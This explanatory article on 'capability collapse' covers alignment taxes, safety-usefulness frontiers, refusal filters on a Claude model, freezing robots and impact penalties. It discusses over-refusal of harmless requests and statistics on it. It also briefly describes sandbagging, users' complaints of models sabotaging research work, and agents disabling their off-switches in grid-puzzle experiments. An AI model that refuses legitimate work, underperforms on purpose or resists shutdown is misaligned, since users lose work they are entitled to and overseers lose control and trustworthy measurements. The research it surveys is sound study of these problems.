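# Capability collapse: when alignment constraints leave an AI system safe but no longer useful

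## What it means for a safe system to stop being useful

Constraints that keep an AI system from doing harm can also take away some of what people wanted it for. Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, but a student who asked it how cells divide would probably have received an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Headlines the next day included The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026).

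Capability collapse is the extreme form of that loss, in which no available version of a system meets both a safety requirement and a usefulness floor. The safety requirement is the lowest level of measured safety that a developer, customer or regulator will accept. Usefulness is how much of people's legitimate work the system does, and how well. The usefulness floor is the lowest level of usefulness at which a given user would still choose the system.

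Suppose a hospital requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the dangerous requests in a test, and has no use for one that completes fewer than 60% of its staff's ordinary tasks. The supplier offers three versions. Version A refuses 80% of the dangerous requests and completes 90% of the ordinary tasks, B manages 96% and 70%, and C manages 99% and 30%. B meets both requirements, so there is no collapse, even though C completes too few tasks to be useful. If a regulator then raises the refusal requirement to 98%, only C is safe enough, and the hospital has no version it can use. Capability has collapsed, although the models haven't changed. The collapse would end, without either standard being relaxed, if the supplier built a fourth version that managed 98% and 65%.

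"Capability collapse" is not a standard term, and writers on AI safety more often use "alignment tax" for the losses that constraints cause. Safety training is extra training that a developer gives a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training shifts the first model toward outputs that score well. The same procedure makes a raw model easier to use (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*), so safety training can add usefulness as well as remove it. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers usually measure lost usefulness as a drop in a benchmark score.

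Small drops in benchmark scores are hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models' scores were so close that small gaps meant little. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A two-point fall after safety training may therefore be noise, and a flat score on a benchmark that no longer separates the best models may hide a real loss. Filters can also distort scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5 ran inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts, and the tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who didn't check that log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus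 4.8's answers.

### Sabotage, overcaution and deliberate limits

Model collapse is a separate problem in which quality declines over successive generations of models when developers train each one on text generated by earlier models. It does not involve safety requirements.

Sandbagging is closer to capability collapse. A sandbagging model underperforms on purpose, for instance on a test whose result might lead its developer to restrict it. The model still has the ability, and loosening a constraint would not help. The remedy is to detect the underperformance.

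Developers also block some abilities deliberately. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) call this capability control and argue that it should be a separate goal from alignment. They say alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers can impose these limits through the training data, changes to the model's internals, or guardrails around the system. A model that will not help build a biological weapon has lost no usefulness in the sense defined above, because that work was never legitimate. Deliberate blocks start to reduce usefulness when they cover dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components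 of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that stops a poisoner from asking about those components will also stop a pharmacologist.

Users have trouble telling these cases apart because all they see is poor work. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that Anthropic attributed such trouble to overcaution. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research when serving the model, but said it had limited some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. Sandbagging, overcaution and deliberate training limits would each call for a different repair.

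### The alignment tax

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is any performance, money or time given up to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that reliably tries to do what people want of it. The earliest use of "alignment tax" that Wiktionary records is in a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

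Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* includes a February 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment adds, so the idea referred to delay before it referred to lost competence. Christiano's use of the term was also narrower than today's. He shared the slides from his talk in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Rohin Shah commented there that the talk divided the problem into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects, and applied the tax only to alignment. People now also use the term for the losses caused by content filters and refusals, which have little to do with what a model is trying to do.

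LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment eliminates all of the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. Capability collapse lies at the Max Tax end, but it begins before the tax reaches 100%, because a system that keeps a third of its performance is practically worthless to a user who needs half. Christiano's two responses, in LessWrong's summary, are to have the will to pay the tax, which means that companies and governments hold a system back until it is aligned, and to reduce the tax through better methods. The first amounts to lowering the usefulness floor. The hospital's supplier was attempting the second with a fourth version.

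In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post published by early January 2023, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having one aligned enough to release. By Leike's rough estimate, developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He put the wait at about nine months the first time and said three months was enough once the tools existed.

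Leike proposed a common unit for the performance tax: the extra computing an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (Leike also gives the example of a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He puts this tax at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because the unaligned model also has to write one answer.) The unit works as long as more computing restores the lost performance. If a filter blocks a request every time, no number of attempts will produce the answer, and the tax on that task has no upper limit. Such losses lead to collapse much faster than a drop of a few points in a test score.

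A developer can also trade one tax for another. Anthropic estimated that refining its biology filter before releasing Fable 5 would delay general access by weeks or months. It instead released the model with a very broad filter. In Leike's terms, this avoided a time-to-deployment tax on every user but imposed a heavy performance tax on biologists.

The alignment tax can even be negative. On prompts from OpenAI's public testing page, human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because raw models are hard to steer toward being helpful. Leike cautioned that this comparison left out content restrictions, and that refusing legitimate requests could itself be a performance tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, argues that the pull toward more capable AI is almost inescapable, and that researchers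 should therefore seek methods that both reduce dangerous behavior and raise general ability. If such methods covered every safety requirement, capability collapse could not happen. The InstructGPT result does not show that they can, because it involved following instructions, a part of alignment that customers already wanted.

Dung and Mai give an example of an alignment tax that is far too high. AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, so a rule against building anything more capable would meet a very strict safety requirement. The rule is unworkable, though, because more capable systems are so beneficial that many developers would keep building them. People used AI in search engines and spam filters in 2010, and that technology has not become any worse since, but better systems have raised the standard for usefulness. A safe system prevents no harm if its would-be users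 run an unsafe one instead, so Dung and Mai count unwillingness or inability to pay the tax as one of seven general ways in which alignment techniques can fail to provide safety. They add in a footnote that even a mathematical guarantee of safety would not help if the guaranteed system performed too poorly for anyone to adopt it.

### Useless to whom

How useful a system must be to be worth using depends on the user and the task. In August 2026, after a revision that let many more harmless questions through, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." A virologist had little reason to choose it, even though an accountant would not have noticed any restriction. An average over all users could easily make such a model look almost unimpaired.

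The launch version of the filter unexpectedly affected Rob Patro, a genomics researcher who maintains salmon, a widely used program for analyzing RNA data. Patro wanted help rewriting salmon in another programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the detailed request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro concluded that Fable was not useful for research-level computer science. This is one person's experience, and it falls short of capability collapse because Patro had already done several similar rewrites with Opus models. Patro could still use a model that was safe enough for Anthropic and useful enough for this work, but lost whatever the newer model would have added.

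Few users state a floor as a number, but it tends to show in what they do. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Leike's estimates suggest that floors can differ widely. A performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, which have no rival product to beat. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the bill to 11%, which a developer might well pay.

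### Where the usefulness goes

Constraints reduce usefulness in five main ways. A developer can give a system an objective so cautious that doing nothing scores higher than any useful action. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. It can also weaken abilities unrelated to any danger, and OpenAI saw InstructGPT's scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation. A safety classifier, usually a smaller model that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous, will block some harmless ones too. Limits on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools, can leave work unfinished when the agent lacks a permission or has to wait for a person's approval.

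A single system can have several of these constraints at once, and there is a good safety argument for stacking them. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten protections each fail a tenth of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But stacking can also make the system less useful. Ten independent layers that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless requests would let only about 60% of them through. If all ten layers stop the same harmless requests, the loss stays at 5%, but layers that agree so closely may also miss the same dangerous requests. Dung and Mai show that protections which always fail together are no better than one.

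## How the trade-off between safety and usefulness is charted

A constraint usually has a setting that makes it stricter or looser. A developer can put more weight on a penalty for harmful answers during training, lower the score at which a safety classifier blocks a request, or add safety examples to the training data. To find out how much usefulness is lost at each degree of strictness, researchers run the system at several values of the setting and score each version on separate tests of safety and usefulness. They then plot each version as a point on a chart with the two scores as its axes.

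Researchers next drop the dominated versions. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, according to the standard definition in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for balancing several goals. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot at five settings and, as in the hospital example, scores each version's safety by the dangerous requests it refuses and its usefulness by the ordinary tasks it completes.

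| Version | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.50 |

C dominates E because C is safer and more useful. No other version dominates E, because E is safer than A and B and more useful than D. The frontier therefore consists of A, B, C and D.

Along this frontier, each further gain in safety reduces usefulness by more. Going from A to B gains 0.20 of safety and loses 0.05 of usefulness. Going from B to D gains 0.17 of safety and loses 0.50 of usefulness, which is almost twelve times as much per unit of safety. A user who needs usefulness of at least 0.50 and safety of at least 0.88 can use only C, because D is safe enough but not useful enough. If the safety requirement rises to 0.95, capability collapse occurs, because only D is safe enough and its usefulness is 0.40. A new version as safe as D with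 another 0.10 of usefulness would end the collapse.

### Getting the points right

The chart is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes between versions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese language model, describes a case where two things changed. The developers raised the number of harmful requests behind their refusal examples from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general training data the same, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, nearly doubled. Restoring the general data's share removed most of the over-refusal. These trial runs used only 34 harmless prompts, so the effect sizes are rough. The developers later varied the share of general data on its own, from 10% to 60%.

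A stricter safety setting doesn't always prevent more violations. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compares five increasingly strict sets of rules for AI agents. The three loosest prevented no violations, and agents completed 35.6% of their tasks under each. The fourth prevented about 60% of violations but cut task success to 13.3%. The fifth prevented 68% but halved task success to 6.7%.

Turning a safety setting up too far can make a model both less safe and less useful, like E in the example. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a way to make models refuse more by amplifying internal signals linked to refusal. As the amplification grew, refusals of dangerous requests rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, probably because the interference disrupted the model's reasoning. Refusals of harmless requests also rose.

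The tests for safety and usefulness also have to measure different things. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which agents work with simulated tools. Under its original grading instructions, helpfulness essentially meant completing the task safely, so a gain in safety could have counted on both axes. After Plaut deleted the references to safety, the helpfulness and safety scores had almost no correlation across the recorded attempts used for training.

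Chance is another problem, because the best score among many versions is often partly due to luck. One remedy is to choose versions using one set of test questions and report their scores on another. *The Safety Operator* (2026) does this for tuned versions of a safety instruction. With the original instruction, 13.81% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 19.59% of harmless requests (over-refusal). In the selection round, no tuned version reduced successful attacks without increasing over-refusal. The researchers retested the ten that came closest, and the best of them cut attack success to 9.13% while over-refusal rose to 20.92%. That rise is within the original instruction's margin of error, which extended to 20.97%, so the safer version may have increased over-refusal very little.

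### Two ways to choose a point

One way to choose is to decide how much each measure matters and add them up. Give safety a weight *w* between 0 and 1, give usefulness the rest, and take the version with the highest total:

total = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × usefulness

At a weight of *w* = 0.5, B has the highest total, 0.85. A is highest when *w* is below 0.20, B from there to about 0.75, and D above that. The totals are 0.90 − 0.10*w* for B, 0.55 + 0.35*w* for C, and 0.40 + 0.57*w* for D. C is never highest, because its total exceeds B's only when *w* is above 0.778 and exceeds D's only when *w* is below 0.682.

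The chart shows why. At C's safety level of 0.90, a straight line from B to D is at a usefulness of about 0.61, above C's 0.55. Versions with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on *w*. The winner is the last point that line touches as it slides outward, and B or D is always farther out than C.

Frontiers that bend inward generally cause this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, a weighted sum finds only the endpoints if the whole frontier bends inward. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same result from an experiment with a simple learning agent. Weighted sums found only the extreme solutions, while a method that tracked all undominated options found most of the frontier.

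A small change in the weight given to safety can also abruptly change which system scores best. *SLIM* (2026) describes combining several specialized versions of a Llama model, one of them trained for safety, and choosing the mix by a weighted average of four ability scores and a safety score. The best mix tested included the safety model when safety had the same weight as each ability, but not when safety's weight fell below about 0.88 of that.

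The other way to choose is to set a safety requirement and take the most useful version that meets it. At a requirement of 0.88 this gives C, which no weighted sum could select. This method also makes a collapse obvious, because the chosen version is then below the user's floor. A weighted sum can hide a collapse, because some version always has the highest total. At *w* = 0.8 that version is D, with a total of 0.856, which doesn't show that D is useless to a user with a floor of 0.50.

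Developers can also build a requirement into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a method that collects separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and treats harmlessness as a constraint while training for helpfulness. The paper's own method adds a probabilistic guarantee that the model meets the constraint.

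Weights can still select C if they apply to shortfalls. This method measures how far each version falls short of the best safety score on the chart, 0.97, and the best usefulness score, 0.95. It multiplies each shortfall by its weight and picks the version whose larger result is lowest. With a weight of 0.8 on safety, that version is C, at 0.08, compared with 0.11 for D and 0.136 for B. Chen and colleagues note that this method, called Tchebycheff scalarization, can reach every part of a frontier but makes training slower.

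### A measured frontier

In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) published a frontier of this kind with all its numbers. They started from a public dataset in which people had compared two replies to each request and rated the harm of each from 0 to 3. They kept 3,552 difficult cases, in which the more helpful reply was also the more harmful one.

The system chose between two replies. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, scored both for helpfulness alone. If one reply's score exceeded the other's by more than a threshold, the system used that reply. Otherwise, a safety rule picked the less harmful one. Raising the threshold applied the safety rule to more cases, so varying the threshold traced the frontier.

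Overman and Bayati set the threshold by fixing a requirement. They chose six limits on average excess harm, meaning how much more harmful the chosen reply was than the safer one. For each limit α they took the smallest threshold that satisfied

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *R* is the average excess harm on *n* practice cases. The second term is a margin for the limited sample, and with 500 cases it is about 0.002. They tested each threshold on 500 other cases and repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

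| Limit on excess harm | Measured excess harm | Chose the more helpful reply | Cases sent to the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 35.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 27.0% | 82.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Safety rule alone | 0.000 | 15.6% | 100% |

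Here too, helpfulness fell faster as the harm limit tightened, but it never dropped abruptly. Reducing excess harm by 0.1 lowered helpfulness by about 4 percentage points when the limit was loose and about 7 when it was strict. A user who needed the more helpful reply at least 30% of the time could accept a harm limit of 0.25, but at 0.20 none of the tested settings would have worked.

The results overstate performance at the safe end of the frontier and understate it at the useful end. The safety rule relied on the same human harm ratings that the researchers used to score it, so it could not make the mistakes a real safety model would. GPT-4.1 did little better than chance at picking the more helpful reply, although the cases were deliberately hard. The paper's text also describes the strictest setting as more than twice as helpful as the safety rule, but the setting's 21.4% is only about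 1.4 times the rule's 15.6%. The system only picked between ready-made replies, so the frontier may look different for a chatbot that writes its own.

Overman and Bayati compared their system with a router that sent cases to GPT-4.1 or the safety rule at random. Random routing produces the straight line between two options, and every setting in the table did better than that line. In the five-version example, C does worse than random routing between B and D. Sending 59% of requests to D and the rest to B would average 0.90 on safety, the same as C, and 0.61 on usefulness. Random routing would not prevent the collapse at a safety requirement of 0.95, because about 88% of requests would have to go to D and average usefulness would be 0.46. An average also gives weak protection, since someone whose dangerous request reached D could resend it until B answered.

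### Producing many versions of a language model

The most direct way to trace a frontier is to train a separate model for each point. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, charts helpfulness against harmlessness at five weights between 0.2 and 0.8. The computing time adds up quickly. Plaut's experiments took about 20 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for each training configuration, and roughly 400 GPU-days in total, for a single benchmark and fairly small models.

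Evenly spaced weights can waste much of that effort. In the five-version example, moving *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 takes eleven trials and finds only A, B and D. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *SURF* that equal steps in the weight move the result unequal distances along the frontier. Their method measures the gaps between neighboring points and adjusts the weights to make the gaps more even. They tested it on a small model that summarized Reddit posts, with summary quality and factual accuracy as the two goals. With evenly spaced weights, the longest gap was 5.9 times the shortest. Their method reduced this ratio to 2.9, although the second figure varied a lot between test batches.

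Mixing two trained models takes much less computation. A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and if two models share a design and starting point, a developer can average their parameters in any proportion without further training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-trained models with the raw models they came from, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic writing fell as the raw model's share grew. On a test of hazardous knowledge, one of the models scored between 60% and 62% throughout, so the shape of the chart depended on which safety test the researchers plotted.

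The mixtures get no training of their own, so they can fall well short of the best possible trade-off. Jiang and colleagues measured this with hypervolume, a common score for a whole frontier. With two measures, hypervolume is the area of the chart that at least one version matches or beats, counted from a chosen reference point. With the reference at zero, the five-version example has a hypervolume of 0.833. In the Reddit test, mixing two models gave a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separately trained models at even weights.

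A developer can also train one model that takes the preference as part of its input. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request and rewarded answers according to those percentages. The model's performance depended on which percentages it was trained on. Training mostly near an even split worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the frontier collapse for humor and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues therefore kept shifting training toward the preferences the model handled worst. Their method used about 9 GPU-hours, a tenth of what training a separate model for each preference would use, and produced the best frontier on most of their tasks. However, the reward is still a weighted sum, so the method could still miss an option like C.

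Training models for different preferences matters more than only stating a preference in the prompt. *MATO* (2026) compares the two approaches. Prompting gave good answers, but changing the percentages in the prompt did not reliably change the balance, so its points were poorly spread on the chart.

### Moving along the frontier and moving it outward

A developer who replaces B with C moves along the frontier, gaining safety and giving up usefulness. Moving the frontier outward means finding new versions that dominate some of the old ones. In the example, moving along the frontier cannot end the collapse at 0.95, because every point on it fails one of the two standards.

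Plaut trained four openly available models for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other, and for both at once. The changes in their safety and helpfulness scores fell close to a single downward line, so models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. Training for both at once did not move the models off that line.

Agents can score beyond that line. On ToolEmu's scale of 0 to 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of Plaut's four models, scored 2.25 and 1.39 before the extra training. The training data included examples of good combined strategies, such as looking up information and then offering the user clear options. Plaut doesn't know why the models failed to learn them, but suggests that the joint training may have had too little data.

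In another experiment, better training examples moved the frontier outward. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, started with a Llama 3 model that gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. They measured helpfulness by how often a model's answers beat the starting model's, so the starting model scores 50%. Training for safety alone raised harmlessness to 90.4% but lowered helpfulness to 35.9%. Training for helpfulness alone raised helpfulness to 68.3% but lowered harmlessness to 30.0%. They then sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained the model to prefer the most helpful of the safe ones. The version trained on both goals at once reached 99.5% harmlessness and 54.4% helpfulness, scoring higher on both measures than the starting model and the model trained only for safety.

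Huang and colleagues nevertheless saw a ceiling, because sampling 64 answers per prompt did no better than sampling 16. They attribute this to plainly dangerous prompts, which they say leave little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful. Their method rewrites such prompts to combine them with other intentions, and they report an average gain of 4.6% across the goals.

To compare two methods fairly, researchers need to vary the settings of both. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a model to give bad medical advice, as a stand-in for a narrow skill, and tried to keep its behavior normal elsewhere. Putting more weight on about 300 examples of good behavior helped, but the model learned the skill less well. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original answers to those examples gave a better frontier. In a second experiment, the method with the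 most desirable result had no obvious setting to vary, so it appeared as a single point. A developer can't tell from that point what the method could offer under a stricter requirement.

The trade-off sometimes disappears among the versions researchers have found. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better versions of the software surrounding an AI agent. On one benchmark, early rounds produced two undominated versions, each better than the other on one of the two measures. By the last round, a single version was best on both.

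### Three or more objectives

An option that is dominated on two measures may no longer be dominated when a third is added. Suppose C takes four seconds to answer and E takes one. C no longer dominates E, because E is faster. For a user who will wait at most two seconds and needs a usefulness of at least 0.50 and a safety of at least 0.85, E is the only acceptable version, although a chart of only safety and usefulness would still show C as the better choice.

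With three measures, the frontier is usually a surface, which is hard to read on paper. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) charts harmlessness, humor and helpfulness in flat plots of two measures each, and adds summary scores such as hypervolume, which is a volume when there are three measures. Each plot hides the third measure, a weakness it shares with the chart that hides E's speed.

A single method is less likely to come out best when more qualities are measured. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. DPO and KTO did best on accuracy, PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity.

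Tracing the surface takes far more runs. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. At Plaut's 20 GPU-hours per run, all 1,001 runs would take one GPU more than two years. That is a strong reason to prefer a single model that takes the preference as an input, although Lee and colleagues tested theirs with at most three objectives.

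Fixed requirements still work with any number of objectives if the developer sets a minimum for all but one and maximizes the last. But each new minimum can remove options and cannot add any. At a safety requirement of 0.88, C was good enough for the user with a floor of 0.50. If that user also refuses to wait more than two seconds, C no longer qualifies, and capability has collapsed at a safety level that was achievable without the time limit.

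## Objectives so cautious that doing nothing scores best

An agent's objective is the score its designers build it to maximize. If possible harm lowers that score and doing nothing avoids all harm, the agent may stay idle even though nobody has trained it to refuse and no filter blocks its actions.

### The freezing robot

An early example comes from robots that move through crowds. A common way to steer them is to predict where each nearby person will walk, treat the space that person might occupy as dangerous, and look for a path through the rest. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how, when the crowd gets complex enough, the planning software rates every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops.

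A robot may be unable to find a safe path through a crowd because its forecasts of where people will walk get worse the further ahead it predicts, so the areas it avoids grow until they fill the room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that the problem remains even if the robot knows everyone's path in advance. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them, even when they would have let it through. This caution can also be unsafe, as in one cafeteria run where a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

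The fix was to account for people making room. Trautman's software forecasts the robot's path and everyone else's together, favoring combinations in which the paths all bend a little to avoid each other. The robot then follows its own path from that forecast. Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. The best version did about as well as a person steering by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square meter. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The robot became more useful without loosening the safety standard, because the old planner's estimate of where the danger lay had been wrong.

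Geometric planners still freeze in denser crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot crossing a square three meters wide. With 11 pedestrians, a robot using a standard planner called ORCA reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of trials. With 21, it succeeded in 74.8% and froze more often, even though it knew everyone's exact position and speed. A robot trained by trial and error succeeded in 86.4% of trials in the densest crowd and stood still less than 1% of the time.

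That robot's training reward included a penalty for getting too close to people. Zhang and colleagues shrank the penalty as more people came near, because otherwise the penalties would add up and outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Without this adjustment, success in the densest crowd fell to 80.4%. Two older learned methods succeeded only about 10% and 12% of the time in that crowd, so learning alone was not enough. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes another way to reduce freezing: the robot follows people who are already moving in a helpful direction.

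### Penalties for impact

A robot in a crowd mainly has to avoid collisions. Nobody can list every harm that a general-purpose agent might do, so some researchers have proposed penalizing large changes of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's reward:

score = reward − λ × impact

The number λ sets how much impact matters. Suppose an agent can do nothing (reward 0, impact 0), carry out a modest plan (reward 5, impact 2) or carry out a large one (reward 10, impact 8).

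| λ | Do nothing | Modest plan | Large plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Large plan |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Modest plan |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −6 | Modest plan |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −14 | Do nothing |

The large plan scores best while 10 − 8λ is greater than 5 − 2λ, or when λ is below 5/6. The modest plan then scores best until λ reaches 2.5, where its score falls to zero. Above 2.5, the agent does nothing. Between 5/6 and 2.5, a stricter penalty doesn't make the agent less useful, but a tiny increase past 2.5 removes all its remaining usefulness.

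A designer who doesn't know the right λ could start with a value so high that the agent stays idle, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may be dangerous. The designer might take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing, and the next step might lead straight to harmful behavior.

A small change to the example produces such a jump. If the modest plan has an impact of 5 instead of 2, it never scores highest, and as λ falls, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the large plan at λ = 1.25. The modest plan can score highest only if its impact is below 4. At 5, it is like version C in the earlier five-version example, which a fixed requirement could select but a weighted sum could not.

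There may be no safe value of λ. News that a powerful AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, in which case every action would have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to allow a chosen impact. In one of them, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. A laser with only one correct coordinate would miss, so each AI can treat its own answer as having little effect. Together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

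Impact is also hard to measure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the world with and without the AI on millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that defining low impact still raises many theoretical and practical problems.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure something narrower, the agent's own ability to achieve other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. For each one, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after waiting. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and divides by the total for waiting:

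score = reward − λ × (total change in ability) / (total ability after waiting)

Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could earn 10 on each after waiting. Breaking a vase leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second to 2. The total change is 8 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.4λ. The penalty counts gains too, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

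Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid puzzles. In one, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck. In others, it could bump into a person or disable its off-switch. An agent without the penalty caused the unwanted side effect in three of the five puzzles. The full version, with λ at 0.67, got the best possible outcome in all five. The extra goals were random, so the designers did not have to specify what counted as a side effect, and as few as five goals were enough in the crate puzzle.

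The penalty also kept the agent from ever reaching its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else. The total change then equaled the total ability, so the score was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. This caused a small capability collapse in a simpler version of the method, which learned by trial and error without planning ahead. That version left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no value of λ made it both accept shutdown and finish its other tasks. Planning ahead solved the problem by letting the agent account for the delayed effects of its actions.

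### Can a penalty ignore human values?

Rohin Shah, responding in 2018 to an earlier version of Turner's proposal, argued that it is hard for an impact penalty to be value-free, safe and useful at once. A value-free penalty depends only on the size of a change, not on whether people would welcome it. Curing a disease and spreading one might change the world by similar amounts. Designers would then have to choose between a penalty strict enough to block the cure and one loose enough to allow some catastrophes. They could tell the agent which changes are good, but the penalty was attractive because it was supposed to work without that information.

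Turner replied in later essays, collected as *Reframing Impact*, that the penalty could apply to gains in the agent's own power instead of changes to the world. Power helps with almost any goal, so the main danger of an agent with the wrong goal is that it has a reason to take power from people. The penalty could prevent this without a list of human values, and many useful jobs would barely trigger it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the experiments with random goals, which support the idea that a penalty can work even when the correct goal is unknown.

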